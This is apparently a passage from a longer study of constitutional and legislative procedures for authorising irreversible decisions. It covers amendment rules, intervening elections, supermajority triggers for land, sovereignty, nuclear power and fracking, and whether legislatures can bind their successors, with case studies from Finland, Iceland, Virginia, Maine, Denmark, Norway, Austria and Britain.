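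A legislature can let broad majorities skip a wait in an emergency, as Sweden does. Finland's experience suggests that such exceptions can become routine. Finnish constitutional changes normally needed a simple majority, an election, and then a two-thirds majority in the new parliament. If five sixths of those voting declared a proposal urgent, parliament could pass it at once by a two-thirds majority. Members used this route mainly for "exception laws," which departed from the constitution without changing its text. Of the 768 laws that parliament passed by the constitutional procedure between 1919 and 1974, Anckar counts 657 as exception laws, most of them limiting property rights. Any 34 of the 200 members could block the urgent route, so these laws had wide support. But wide support is common in a crisis, when a delay would be most useful.

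### Does an election supply consent?

Some constitutions, including those of Belgium and Iceland, require parliament to be dissolved as part of the amendment procedure. According to the *Report on Choosing the Date of an Election*, the aim is to involve the electorate indirectly, by letting voters choose the members who will have the power to amend the constitution.

The result of an intervening election can hardly be called consent to a particular decision, because voters choose on many issues at once. Suppose that 60 of 100 voters oppose a dam and 40 support it. One party promises the dam and lower taxes, and the other promises neither. If 20 of the dam's opponents care more about lower taxes, the first party wins 60 to 40. It can then say that the country has approved the dam, although 60 percent of voters oppose it.

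Finland also has the longest record of whether pending measures feature in election campaigns. From 1907 to 1987, a third of parliament could delay an ordinary bill until after the next election. *Hallituksen esitys Eduskunnalle laiksi valtiopäiväjärjestyksen muuttamisesta* (1991), the government bill to abolish most of this power, says that the fate of delayed bills never became a central election issue. In the Netherlands, where the government usually times amendments to fit a regular election, constitutional lawyers have long complained that campaigns hardly mention them.

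An election can change the outcome by changing who is in power. In Belgium, the first vote only lists the constitutional articles that the next parliament may revise. Members need not write the new text until after the election, when it needs a two-thirds majority to pass. In 1965 a coalition of Catholics and Socialists passed a list for a reform of relations between French and Dutch speakers, but the coalition lost its two-thirds majority at the election. The Liberals, who opposed the reform, replaced the Socialists in government, and the second vote never took place. A major reform did not pass until 1970. Tsebelis's chapter also describes how the parliament elected in June 2010 avoided the intervening election by using a temporary clause that let it revise a list of provisions itself, still by a two-thirds majority.

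In Greece, two successive parliaments must approve a constitutional revision, one by three fifths and the other by a simple majority, in either order. If the first parliament reaches three fifths, the next can write the amendment by simple majority. A governing party that expects to lose the election between them therefore has a reason to keep the first vote below three fifths, so that the winners will need three fifths themselves. In 2019 the left lost an election midway through a revision, and the new right-wing majority dropped the left's proposals to separate church and state and to let citizens initiate referendums.

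An intervening election is better at testing whether support extends beyond one government than whether the decision is right. Suppose that each of two parties wins half of all elections. If only the governing party backs a dam, the dam has about an even chance of passing the second vote. If both parties back it, the election makes little difference. The election is a useful safeguard against a government that wants to change the rules in its own favor, but it offers little protection when both parties misjudge how a dam will affect fish.

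### Iceland's draft constitution

Iceland's parliament, the Althing, must dissolve as soon as it passes a constitutional amendment, and the amendment takes effect only if the next Althing passes the same text. After the country's banks collapsed in 2008, a council of 25 people from outside parliament drafted a new constitution. In an advisory referendum in October 2012, with a turnout of 49 percent, two thirds of those voting wanted a new constitution based on the draft. The economist Thorvaldur Gylfason, who sat on the council, has written that 32 of the 63 members of the Althing publicly supported the new constitution.

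The Althing never held the first vote, because opponents prolonged the debate until the session ended in March 2013. In the election the following month, the two main opposition parties, which did not want the draft, won 38 seats after a campaign largely about household debt. The new Althing did not revive the bill.

The same electorate backed the draft and, six months later, elected a majority that opposed it. These results are compatible because the referendum was about the constitution, while most people were thinking about other issues when they voted in April. Anyone who treats the election as the voters' verdict on the draft has to explain why it should outweigh a referendum on the draft itself.

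As in Denmark, the compulsory election gives a government a reason to leave the first vote until just before a regular election. Opponents can then block an amendment by delaying it for only a few weeks. The outgoing Althing passed a temporary alternative before it dissolved, and the new one confirmed it. Until April 2017 the Althing could amend the constitution without an early election if two thirds of members voting agreed and voters approved the change in a referendum, with yes votes from at least 40 percent of the electorate. Nobody used this alternative, so the election requirement was not the only obstacle to amendment.

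### Letting a minority hold a bill

Finland's rule for ordinary bills began in 1906, when a single chamber elected by universal suffrage replaced a diet of four estates. The rule was meant to slow legislation as an upper chamber would. After a bill passed, 67 of the 200 members could vote to hold it until after the next election. The new parliament could then approve or reject the bill by simple majority, but not change its text. The rule had exceptions, mainly for taxes lasting no more than a year.

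Helander, in *Reunahuomautuksia* (1991), gives the figures for the seventy years after independence.

| | 1917–1944 | 1945–1965 | 1966–1986 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills passed by parliament | 2,099 | 2,928 | 4,753 | 9,780 |
| Votes on holding a bill | 137 | 94 | 166 | 397 |
| Bills held | 46 | 38 | 18 | 102 |
| Held bills approved later | 12 | 6 | 2 | 20 |

The minority delayed about one bill in a hundred. Only a fifth of the delayed bills ever became law in their original form, and in the last two decades only one in nine did. Helander concludes that the rule, which was meant to slow legislation, had come to block it.

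The low approval rate for held bills was partly a result of procedure. The Finnish government reports that after the Second World War parliament rejected 22 held bills because their effective date had already passed and members could not amend them, even to change the date. About a quarter of all held bills lapsed because parliament had passed a replacement, usually with concessions to the opposition. Since the minority chose to hold the most disputed bills, the low approval rate doesn't show that voters had turned against them.

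Holding bills served none of its original purposes well. The government found that it had hardly improved the bills' technical quality. The minority used it mostly in disputes over money, and 12 of the 18 bills it held between 1981 and 1990 were spending cuts. In 1987 parliament shortened the wait to one annual session, so the wait included an election only at the end of a term.

The bills that governments changed or never introduced probably mattered more than those the minority delayed. A government could be sure of passing its program only with 134 seats, so it either formed a very broad coalition or bargained with the opposition. This encouraged consensus, but it also let parties trade support on one bill for favors on another and made it hard for voters to know whom to blame. Helander wanted to abolish the rule for these reasons, and parliament did so in 1992 but kept it for cuts to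 basic social security.

Mattila (1997), in *From Qualified Majority to Simple Majority*, estimated how abolition shifted power among the parties. He used the Shapley–Shubik index, which measures how often each party supplies the deciding votes across every order in which parties could join a coalition. Using data from four parliaments elected since 1983, he calculated that large parties gained power and parties with about 10 to 25 seats lost the most. If government parties always vote together, the opposition loses all its power, because a government with a simple majority no longer needs its votes.

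Mattila expected abolition to lead to smaller and longer-lasting coalitions, fewer bills and more controversial laws. He thought it was too early to test this, and his index measures what parties could do rather than what they did. At least at first, broad coalitions continued without the rule that had seemed to explain them. The first government after the change, formed in 1995, had 143 seats, more than even the old rule would have required.

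Denmark has a narrower version. Under Section 73 of its constitution, a third of the Folketing (60 members) can demand within three weekdays that a bill on the expropriation of property wait until after an election, and the bill becomes law only if the new Folketing passes it again. The Finnish government notes that the Danish drafters modelled this on Finland's rule but confined it to a basic right. The choice of expropriation makes sense for a project like a reservoir, because a later parliament can compensate a farmer for a flooded field but not return it.

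The minority seems never to have used the power, so we can't judge how it works in practice. The same number of Danish members can demand a referendum on most other bills, but the constitution exempts expropriation bills. In 1963 they demanded one on four laws about the ownership and use of land, and voters rejected all four. A referendum lets voters decide on a particular law, which an election can't do.

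### Virginia and the meaning of "election"

Many American states once required the legislature to approve a constitutional amendment both before and after an election, and about fifteen still have some form of this rule. In Virginia, both chambers of the General Assembly must pass an amendment, pass it again after the next general election for the House of Delegates, and then submit it to a referendum.

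In 2020 Virginians took the power to draw congressional districts away from the legislature. In 2025 the Democratic majority proposed an amendment to take it back temporarily, in response to redistricting in other states. Democrats held six of the state's eleven U.S. House seats, and their planned map would probably have given them ten. To use the map in November 2026, they needed to pass the amendment before the 2025 election, and early voting had already begun.

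| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 19, 2025 | Early voting for the House of Delegates begins |
| October 31 | The General Assembly passes the amendment for the first time |
| November 4 | Election Day |
| January 2026 | The new General Assembly passes it again |
| April 21 | Voters approve it in a referendum |
| May 8 | The state's highest court declares it void |

Three days before the first vote, the Virginia Attorney General (2025) advised that November 4 alone did not count as the "next general election." A trial judge agreed in January that the first vote had come too late. The Supreme Court of Virginia then let the referendum go ahead before ruling on the case. Voters approved the referendum by 1,604,276 to 1,499,393, or 51.7 percent in favor, according to Kelsey's majority opinion in *Scott v. McDougle* (2026).

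The court then held, by four votes to three, that an election includes the whole period in which people cast ballots. More than 1.3 million people, about 40 percent of those who took part, had voted before October 31, so they could not have considered the amendment when they chose their delegates. The rest had four days, including a weekend, to find out where the candidates stood. The majority pointed out that even one day would have been enough on the state's reading. The state could not name one amendment, among the 63 put to voters since 1971, that had first passed after voting began.

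In dissent, Chief Justice Cleo Powell relied on the wording of the law. A Virginia statute defines a general election as one held "on" a Tuesday in November, and legislators adopted that definition in 1970, while debating the present constitution. Another statute allows early voting in the 45 days "prior to" an election, wording that makes little sense if early voting is part of the election. Powell also noted that the constitution protects voters from having to attend court during an election, so a 45-day election could disrupt trials for months each year.

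These are strong points about the word, but they don't explain what purpose a four-day gap would serve. The Supreme Court of Virginia better explained the rule's purpose, which is to let people choose delegates with the amendment in mind.

The ruling is final in practice. On May 15, 2026, in *McDougle v. Nardo*, the United States Supreme Court refused to suspend it (Levitt, 2026), and the old districts remained in force for the November election.

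The case leaves a gap in Virginia's rule, since legislators could still pass an amendment the day before early voting starts. From 1870 until 1971, the state's constitution prevented this by requiring publication three months before the election. A clear rule would set a minimum number of days between the legislature's first vote and the first ballot any citizen can cast.

The state had argued that courts could not intervene until the referendum was over, so judges canceled the result after 3.1 million people had voted. They could still restore the old map, but such a late ruling would be a more serious problem for an irreversible decision. If the amendment had permitted a dam and the builders had closed the gates in April, a ruling in May would have come too late to stop the valley from flooding. Permission for an irreversible act should not take effect until the courts have resolved any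 challenge to the procedure.

### Do stricter procedures mean fewer amendments?

Single cases can't show how much a procedure matters in general, so political scientists have compared how often different constitutions change. Four of the best-known studies reach different conclusions.

| Study | Sample | Measure of difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Lutz, 1994 | 50 American states and 32 countries | A score for each required step, added together | Harder procedures go with fewer amendments, and longer constitutions with more |
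| Bjørn Erik Rasch and Roger Congleton, 2006 | A small group of OECD countries | The number of separate approvals as well as the size of the majority | More approvals go with fewer amendments |
| Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, 2015 | National constitutions in a large historical data set | Features of the procedure, alongside the amendment rate of the country's previous constitution | The previous rate predicts amendment better than the procedure does |
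| George Tsebelis, 2022 | Democracies around the world | The majorities required of every body that must agree, added together | Strict rules go with few amendments, while loose rules go with few or many |

Lutz also grouped countries by type of procedure. Those that required an election between two votes amended their constitutions less often than those where one parliament could act alone, and more often than those that required a referendum. This fits the idea that an election is a moderate obstacle. The comparison doesn't isolate the election's effect, because countries that require an election often require a large majority as well.

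The studies disagree partly because researchers have to decide in advance how much each obstacle counts. In Tsebelis's index, a simple majority adds 0.5 and a two-thirds majority about 0.67, while an extra condition such as a waiting period usually adds 0.01. Italy's three-month interval therefore hardly affects its score, but Denmark's second vote in a new parliament adds 0.5. Denmark scores 1.51, slightly more than the United States at 1.49, and Sweden's old procedure scores 0.99. These weights follow from the assumption that the same members will vote the same way twice. Someone who thinks three months of scrutiny often changes minds would choose different weights.

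Ginsburg and Melton measure amendment culture by the amendment rate of a country's previous constitution, but this measure may hide some of the effect of the formal rules. If a country copied its old amendment procedure into its new constitution, the earlier rate already reflects how strict that procedure was. Simply comparing countries could lead to the opposite mistake of attributing an effect of culture to the procedure. The same problem arises with supermajority rules for state taxes.

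Tsebelis's findings can explain some of the conflict. A strict rule can block amendments that have majority support, but a loose rule can't make anyone propose them. Countries with loose rules will therefore vary widely in how often they pass amendments, which weakens the average relationship between strictness and amendment frequency even if strict rules do restrain legislatures. All four studies also rely heavily on how often amendments pass, and a count can give a corrected date the same weight as a new electoral system.

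For a legislature that wants to protect one irreversible decision, the number of separate approvals may be a better guide than the overall score. A second vote by the same members a few months later is a weak obstacle in itself, and its value depends mostly on whether someone uses the delay to gather information. A vote by a newly elected parliament is a stronger obstacle, because the project's supporters may no longer be in power.

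## Special thresholds for land, sovereignty and hazardous technologies

An amendment procedure protects the whole constitution. Some constitutions also set stricter voting requirements for particular kinds of acts, such as selling a public forest or giving powers to an international body, and leave most other decisions to a simple majority. These rules are the closest existing models for authorizing something irreversible.

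Each special threshold needs a trigger, a condition that determines when the stricter vote is required. People can disagree about whether a power line "substantially alters" a forest, and whoever settles that disagreement decides whether the legislature votes at all. Constitutional amendment procedures hardly have this problem, because anyone can see whether a bill changes the constitution's text.

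### Parks in Massachusetts and forests in New York

Article 97 of the Massachusetts constitution covers land that public bodies acquired to conserve natural resources. Under the text in 50 Constitutions' *Articles of Amendment*, public bodies can dispose of such land or change its use only if two thirds of each chamber support a law allowing it in a recorded vote. A city therefore needs this vote to pave a park, even if it keeps the land.

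It can be hard to tell which land qualifies. In 2017 the state's highest court held that Article 97 protected a playground in Westfield that the public had used for sixty years. WBUR (2024) reports that opponents relied on that case to challenge Boston's plan to rebuild White Stadium, in Franklin Park, with a professional women's soccer club and share it with the public schools. The plaintiffs argued that the plan needed a vote in the legislature, which the city had not sought.

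A trial judge ruled in April 2025 that the stadium was never intended to be parkland, so Article 97 did not apply. Demolition had already started, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *Judge rules in favor of city, soccer club*. The state's highest court upheld the ruling on August 19, 2026, according to *Massachusetts Highest Court Rules Stadium Parcel Isn't Protected* (2026), by the Olmsted Network, a parks group that had supported the plaintiffs. If the court had reversed the ruling, the legislature would have had to vote on a stadium the city had begun tearing down more than a year earlier.

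New York's Forest Preserve, in the Adirondack and Catskill mountains, "shall be forever kept as wild forest lands," according to the New York State Senate's *Forest preserve to be forever kept wild; certain uses and exceptions authorized* (2018). The state may not lease, sell or exchange the land, or remove or destroy its timber. Any exception requires a constitutional amendment. A majority of all members in each chamber must pass the amendment, a newly elected legislature must pass it again, and the voters must then approve it. None of these steps requires a supermajority.

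Even so, courts have had to decide how much cutting the clause forbids. In 1930 the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, stopped a bobsled run for the 1932 Winter Olympics that would have required cutting about 2,500 trees, but it accepted that the state could cut trees if the amount was not substantial. It applied that test to a network of snowmobile trails in *Protect the Adirondacks! Inc. v New York State Dept. of Envtl. Conservation* (2021). The state counted about 6,000 trees, leaving out those less than three inches thick, while the plaintiffs included smaller ones and counted about 25,000. The court ruled against the trails, but even a ban with no qualifying adjective can come to depend on how much cutting is involved and which trees are counted.

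The exceptions voters have added are more precise. One lets the state straighten dangerous stretches of existing highway, up to a total of 50 miles and 400 acres, with no relocated stretch longer than a mile. The one-mile limit prevents large projects, and the totals limit how many small ones the state can carry out.

New York has also sought permission for facilities after they were built. Protect the Adirondacks, a campaign group, describes a proposed amendment to bring the Mount Van Hoevenberg winter sports complex "into compliance" with the clause. Voters approved such an amendment in November 2025, on the condition that the state add 2,500 acres to the preserve. Because the facilities already existed, voters had little say in whether to build them.

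A weaker rule applies to a separate nature and historical preserve. According to Counsel Stack's *New York Constitution*, the state can dispose of that land if two successive regular sessions of the legislature pass a law to do so. The text does not mention an election or a referendum. New York's legislators sit every year and serve two-year terms, so the same members can vote both times.

### A secret lease in Maine

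Maine's 1993 amendment requires a vote of two thirds of all members elected to each chamber (101 of 151 representatives and 24 of 35 senators) before the state reduces designated public land or "substantially alters" its uses.

Under a statute, land is "reduced" if its acreage shrinks, and its uses are substantially altered if physical changes frustrate the essential purposes for which the state holds it. For the lots in the dispute described below, the purpose was "multiple use," a mixture of timber, wildlife, recreation and other benefits.

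The dispute concerned the New England Clean Energy Connect, a 145-mile power line that would carry electricity from Quebec through Maine to Massachusetts, with less than a mile crossing two public lots. In December 2014, the state's Bureau of Parks and Lands leased a 300-foot-wide strip to the utility Central Maine Power for $1,400 a year. In August 2021, the trial court, the Maine Business and Consumer Docket, found in *Black v. Cutko* that the bureau had told neither the legislature nor the public beforehand. The bureau had not asked for a two-thirds vote or recorded at the time why it thought none was necessary. The lease became known months or years later.

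The bureau had also signed too early, because state law prohibited such a lease until regulators certified a public need for the line, which they did in 2019. In early 2020 a legislative committee unanimously backed a bill to end the lease, but the pandemic cut the session short before the full legislature could consider it.

That June the bureau and the company signed a replacement lease for $65,000 a year, again without telling the legislature. They called it an "Amended and Restated" lease. The bureau's outside lawyer explained in an email that this name would help show that the new lease did not substantially alter the land "now." A group of legislators, residents and environmentalists sued on the day the bureau signed.

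### Who decides whether a vote is needed

In July 2021, the Maine Legislature's *Joint Resolution, Expressing the Sense of the Legislature* (2021) declared that the lease was a substantial alteration and needed a two-thirds vote. The resolution passed by 28 to 6 in the Senate and 66 to 57 in the House, according to Maine Public's *Seeking To Influence Lawsuit, Maine Lawmakers Declare CMP Corridor Lease Unconstitutional* (2021), but it had no legal force.

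These votes do not show how members would have voted on the lease itself, since a member could want a vote and then approve the line. But 12 senators could have blocked the lease, so the company had good reason to avoid a vote on it.

The trial judge canceled the lease three weeks later. She held that the bureau had to decide publicly, before signing, whether a lease would substantially alter the land. Otherwise the legislature would not know it had anything to vote on, and citizens might miss the deadline to challenge the bureau in court.

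The Maine Supreme Judicial Court reversed her decision in November 2022, in *Black v. Bureau of Parks and Lands*. It agreed that the bureau had to consider each lease separately. It also rejected the bureau's argument that leases to utilities could never count as a substantial alteration, even if they covered an entire lot. But it found that neither the constitution nor the statutes of the time required a public process. The legislature had required hearings for other leases, such as those for fish and shellfish farms, and could have done the same here. In the court's view, signing the lease was itself the bureau's decision that no vote was needed.

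Courts could still check whether the bureau was right, and the justices concluded that it was. The strip covered 32 acres, or 2.6 percent of the two lots. The land had no unique features, loggers had harvested it about every twenty years, and another power line already crossed it.

The court's conclusion about the land is easy to defend. Trees can grow back on a cleared strip in a working forest, so the harm was fairly small and mostly reversible. The procedure is a much worse model for irreversible decisions. The agency that wanted the lease decided privately, without giving reasons, that nobody else had to approve it. Opponents could contest this only after they found out, and by then the lease was in force.

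There was also a practical argument for the ruling. The bureau had granted hundreds of leases and licenses without a formal process, and a hearing for every campsite would waste time. The Maine Legislature's 2022 law, *Process for determination of reduction or substantially altered use of designated land*, leaves the first decision with the bureau but requires it to adopt rules for an objective evaluation, including public notice and comment.

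### Building before the vote

During the lawsuit, opponents of the line also collected signatures for a referendum. On November 2, 2021, 59 percent of voters approved a law that banned such lines in the region. The law also listed uses of this kind of public land, including any power line, that counted as substantial alterations and needed a two-thirds vote. Previously, the bureau had judged which uses counted. The two-thirds requirement applied retroactively to September 2014, just before the first lease.

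The company had started construction in January 2021, less than three months after the petition began to circulate. By the day of the referendum it had cleared about 124 miles of the route and spent nearly $450 million, or 43 percent of the expected cost.

This spending turned into a legal defense. In the Maine Supreme Judicial Court's *NECEC Transmission LLC v. Bureau of Parks & Lands* (2022), the justices held that a retroactive law can't stop a project if the developer has a vested right to continue. A developer gets this right by meeting these conditions:

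1. It holds a valid permit that is no longer open to appeal.
2. The law changes afterward in a way that would remove or severely limit the right to do what the permit allows.
3. Before the change, the developer spent substantial sums in good faith, relying on the permit and without speeding up the work in order to create a vested right.

The last condition is meant to stop developers from rushing to build before a vote. In April 2023 a jury took less than three hours to find unanimously for the company on that question, according to Vermont Public's *Central Maine Power wins 9-0 verdict in jury trial determining vested rights* (2023). The justices had noted earlier that the construction followed a schedule in contracts that predated the referendum.

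In its November 2022 decision, the court also refused to apply the new two-thirds rule to the existing lease. It reasoned that doing so would destroy a contract in violation of the United States Constitution, since the state could achieve its stated aims by applying the rule only to future leases. CAI (2022) reports that Senator Rick Bennett, a plaintiff who had helped draft the 1993 amendment, said he was "appalled."

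The line began commercial operation on January 16, 2026, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *New transmission line connecting Hydro-Quebec to ISO-NE begins commercial operations* (2026). The legislature never voted on whether to approve the lease.

Protecting vested rights is fair to a company that relied on a permit, and without this protection few people would risk money on large projects. But because of it, a safeguard adopted late may not apply to the project that prompted it. A legislature that wants a special vote on hazardous projects should therefore enact that requirement before granting any permit a developer could rely on.

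### Giving powers to international bodies

Section 20 of the *Constitutional Act of Denmark* (1953, Legislationline) requires five sixths of the members of parliament (the Folketing), or 150 of 179, to approve a bill that delegates powers of the Danish authorities to an international body. If the bill wins only an ordinary majority, the government can put it to a referendum. Thirty members can therefore force the government to choose between dropping the transfer and holding a referendum, but they can't block the transfer by themselves.

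The rule mattered most in May 1992, when the Folketing approved the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, by 130 votes to 25. This was 84 percent of those voting but 20 votes short of the requirement, so the treaty went to a referendum. On June 2, 50.7 percent of voters rejected it, which shows that a very large majority in parliament is not reliable evidence that the public agrees. Denmark ratified the treaty only after it had negotiated exemptions and voters had approved it in a second referendum in 1993.

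Governments have a strong incentive to argue that a treaty transfers no powers. Denmark's Ministry of Justice found nine transfers in the EU's proposed constitution, which French and Dutch voters rejected in 2005, but none in the Lisbon Treaty that replaced it. The Folketing therefore approved Lisbon in 2008 by 90 votes to 25 under Section 19, which requires only parliament's ordinary consent. A group of citizens argued before the Supreme Court that the government should have used Section 20. The court ruled for the government in February 2013, more than three years after the treaty took effect. *The Danish Lisbon Judgment* describes both provisions and the case.

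Changing a treaty to stay below a threshold is evasion only if negotiators keep the same transfers of power under different wording, which the court had to rule out. If they actually removed those transfers, Section 20 had its intended effect without anyone having to use it.

Article 115 of Norway's constitution requires three quarters of the votes cast to transfer sovereign powers, with at least two thirds of the members of parliament, the Storting, present. If all 169 members vote, a transfer needs 127 votes. If only the minimum of 113 attend and vote, it needs 85, a bare majority of the whole Storting. In 1992 the Storting voted on joining the European Economic Area, which extends most of the EU's single market to Norway. It had 165 members then, so approval required 124 votes. The three largest parties had won 122 seats at the previous election, too few to approve the agreement alone.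 It passed by 130 to 35.

Norway also has an exception that lets a simple majority approve a transfer "of limited significance," according to the Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2023-2030-P* (2023). In 2018 the Storting used this exception to accept a package of EU energy rules that gave an outside authority certain powers over the Norwegian energy market.

The campaign group No to the EU sued, arguing that the Storting should have used Article 115. The powers formally went to a European body that Norway shares with Iceland and Liechtenstein, but the group argued that the real power went to the EU's own energy agency (No to the EU, *Norwegian Supreme Court to rule on unconstitutional transfer of sovereignty*). The Supreme Court upheld the simple-majority vote in 2023, partly because the powers were limited (Supreme Court of Norway, *The ACER case*).

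The exception is sensible, because without it a quarter of parliament could block a minor technical arrangement. But the simple majority that wants a transfer also makes the first decision about whether a simple majority is enough. The courts are a real but slow check on that decision. The Supreme Court had to rule in 2021 on whether the group's lawsuit was admissible, and its final judgment came five years after the Storting's vote. The delay did no permanent damage, because Norway could leave the energy rules.

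### Nuclear power in Austria and fracking in Victoria

Austria finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, before asking voters whether to turn it on. In November 1978, 50.5 percent said no. The plant never opened, and parliament banned nuclear power by ordinary law the following month. In 1999 parliament put the ban into a constitutional law, which prohibits building nuclear fission power plants and starting up existing ones.

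Lifting the ban would require another constitutional law. At least half of the 183 members of the National Council, the lower house, must be present, and two thirds of those voting must agree. That is 122 votes if everyone votes, but only 62 if 92 members do. A third of the members of either chamber can also demand a referendum, which gives opponents some protection against a vote held when many members are absent.

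The Australian state of Victoria banned fracking, the injection of fluid under high pressure to crack rock and release gas, by an ordinary act in 2017. It also banned exploring for and extracting gas from coal seams. In 2021 it added a section to the state constitution that lets parliament lift these bans only if three fifths of all members in each chamber vote to do so (53 of 88 in the lower house and 24 of 40 in the upper). Labor, then in government, had won 55 seats in the lower house but only 18 in the upper, so the upper house was the main obstacle to lifting the bans later. Whether such a requirement can bind later parliaments is a separate legal question.

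Both rules make prohibition the default, unlike Maine's. Maine's bureau could lease land unless the effects would be substantial, and it decided for itself that the effects of this lease would not be. No official in Austria can license a nuclear power station by finding that its effects would be insubstantial.

The wording still leaves gaps. Austria's ban covers fission but not fusion, and it allows reactors that do not produce energy, such as the small research reactor in Vienna. The law also does not affect plants abroad, such as the one at Temelín in the Czech Republic, near the border. Victoria still allows companies to drill for conventional gas on land if they don't frack.

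### Choosing a trigger

| Rule | What triggers the harder vote | What approval takes |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Disposing of protected land or changing its use | Two thirds of each chamber |
| New York Forest Preserve | Selling or leasing the land, or substantial cutting of trees | Two successive legislatures and a referendum |
| Maine | Reducing the acreage or substantially altering the use | Two thirds of all members of each chamber |
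| Denmark | Delegating powers to an international authority | Five sixths of all members, or a simple majority and a referendum |
| Norway | Transferring powers of more than limited significance | Three quarters of those voting, with two thirds of members present |
| Austria | Lifting the ban on nuclear power stations | Two thirds of those voting, with half of members present |
| Victoria | Lifting the ban on fracking or coal seam gas | Three fifths of all members of each chamber |

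The simplest trigger is a listed object, such as a fission power plant or a particular forest. People can usually tell in advance whether the rule applies, but the list can go out of date, and it misses anything equally dangerous that the drafters didn't think of. A measurable quantity, such as acres or miles, is just as clear and can cover new cases, but it works only if the quantity corresponds to the harm. An acreage threshold, for example, treats an acre of ordinary timber the same as an acre containing the last habitat of a species.

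A threshold that requires judgment, such as "substantial" or "of limited significance", can take account of every relevant factor. But it gives the most power to whoever makes the judgment, and nobody can be sure of the answer until a court has ruled. Anyone defining superintelligence would face the same trade-off.

The cases above suggest how people can get around each kind of trigger. Some of the examples in the table are hypothetical.

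| Trigger | Splitting the project | Relabelling it | Acting before the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed object | Build the roads and buildings for a banned plant as separate projects | Argue that a stadium in a park is not parkland | Start demolition while the courts decide whether the land is protected |
| Measurable quantity | Keep each stage just below the limit | Lease land instead of selling it, so that the acreage stays the same | Finish the work before the limit takes effect |
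| Judgment | Present each stage as minor | Call a new lease an amended one | Spend so much that refusal seems wasteful |

Splitting is easiest when officials assess each project by itself. Maine's highest court compared the new strip with the other 97.4 percent of the land, even though an older line already crossed the lots. If the bureau leased a similar strip every few years, it could describe each as 2.6 percent, and twenty of them would cover about half the land. The court implied that leases might add up but set no limit. New York's highway exception deals with this better by capping the total as well as each stretch.

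Relabelling an act can avoid a special threshold when the rule refers to the act's legal form instead of its effects. Both sides in Maine accepted that a lease doesn't reduce the acreage, because the state still owns the land. But a 25-year lease can do the same damage to a forest as a sale. Massachusetts avoids this particular problem because its rule also covers changes of use.

The agency or majority that wants a project should not decide whether it triggers the stricter vote. An independent body or a court would be a better choice than a minority of legislators, provided that it publishes its reasons and decides before the work begins. If a third of the members can demand a two-thirds vote, almost the same group can then block the project, so the trigger loses its purpose and every minor lease becomes subject to a veto.

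That body should require the vote in doubtful cases where the harm could be permanent, for the same reason that favors refusal in the vote itself.

The trigger for a special vote also has to come early enough to prevent the harm. Voters rejected Zwentendorf after the plant was finished, so its owners lost the cost of building it, but the vote still prevented the hazard because the dangerous step was starting the reactor. With a dam, clearing the valley may destroy a habitat before the reservoir begins to fill. Austria's later law forbids construction and operation separately. A legislature could likewise require one special vote before construction, when little money has been spent, and another before the step that can't be undone.

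## Whether a legislature can bind its successors

If a legislature requires a special vote before anyone builds a dam, how long that requirement lasts depends largely on whether it is in a constitution or an ordinary statute. Removing a rule from a constitution takes a constitutional amendment. A rule in an ordinary statute is much weaker, because when two statutes conflict, the later one normally prevails. A simple majority can therefore repeal a two-thirds requirement and then approve the dam, or pass a new act that overrides the requirement.

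The traditional reason a legislature cannot bind its successors is that no legislature ranks above another. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, quoted in FindLaw's *Can the Senate Bind Itself*, wrote that an earlier parliament could bind the present one only if it were superior. The United States Supreme Court took the same view in 1879, when it held that an Ohio law "permanently" making Canfield a county seat could not stop a later legislature from moving the seat.

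### Two thirds for an early election

Britain's coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats introduced the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011, which set general elections five years apart and stopped the prime minister from calling one whenever the polls were favourable. An early election required the votes of two thirds of all seats in the House of Commons, or 434 of 650. One could also follow a vote of no confidence, passed by simple majority, if no government won the confidence of the House within 14 days.

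| Date | Vote in the Commons | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 19, 2017 | Motion for an early election | 522 | 13 | Passed |
| September 4, 2019 | Motion for an early election | 298 | 56 | Failed |
| September 9, 2019 | Motion for an early election | 293 | 46 | Failed |
| October 28, 2019 | Motion for an early election | 299 | 70 | Failed |
| October 29, 2019 | Bill for an election on December 12 | 438 | 20 | Passed |

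In October 2019, 81 percent of the votes cast on the motion were for an election, but most Labour members abstained, which had the same effect as voting no. The next day Boris Johnson's government introduced a short bill that set a date. Like any other bill, it needed only a majority of those voting in each house. It became law on October 31, three days after the motion failed. The 2011 act's two-thirds rule did not apply to the bill, because it covered motions and not later acts. Parliament repealed the whole act in 2022.

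The two-thirds threshold delayed the election by about two months, even though the bill that finally called it passed with four votes more than two thirds, which it did not need. The threshold also led the government to risk using a bill, which members could amend, instead of a motion, whose wording the 2011 act fixed. An amendment to change the date to December 9 failed by only 315 votes to 295. Labour said it now supported an election because the European Union had postponed the Brexit deadline, but by then two smaller opposition parties were willing to back a bill, so Labour could no longer block one.

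A government with a majority in both houses could remove a statutory two-thirds rule protecting a valley just as quickly.

### When courts enforce a special procedure

Courts in some countries strike down laws that a parliament passed without following a required procedure. Lawyers call a rule that sets such a procedure a "manner and form" requirement, because it prescribes how parliament must pass certain laws but does not forbid them.

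The leading case comes from New South Wales. In 1929 the state's parliament required a referendum to abolish its upper house or to repeal this requirement. Labor won the next election, and in 1930 both houses passed bills to repeal the requirement and abolish the upper house without a referendum. Members of the upper house sued to stop the government from presenting the bills for royal assent. They won in the Australian courts and in 1932 before the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal.

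The referendum requirement was only an act of the state parliament, but it was binding because a British statute of 1865 required colonial parliaments to follow whatever manner and form their own laws prescribed for passing laws about their "constitution, powers, and procedure." Section 6 of the Australia Act 1986 preserves that duty for the Australian states. In 2003 the High Court of Australia applied section 6 to Western Australia, where a bill to repeal the law on electoral districts had passed the upper house without the required majority of all members.

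Oakley (2024) notes in *Does Content Count?* that the New South Wales case and similar ones from South Africa and Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) all concerned legislatures that got their powers from a higher legal document. A sovereign parliament has no higher law above it, but some theorists think it can bind itself too. On their view, a parliament that requires a two-thirds majority for some purpose has redefined "parliament" for that purpose, so a simple majority no longer counts as parliament. Several British judges have expressed sympathy for this idea, but no British court has struck down an act of Parliament on that basis.

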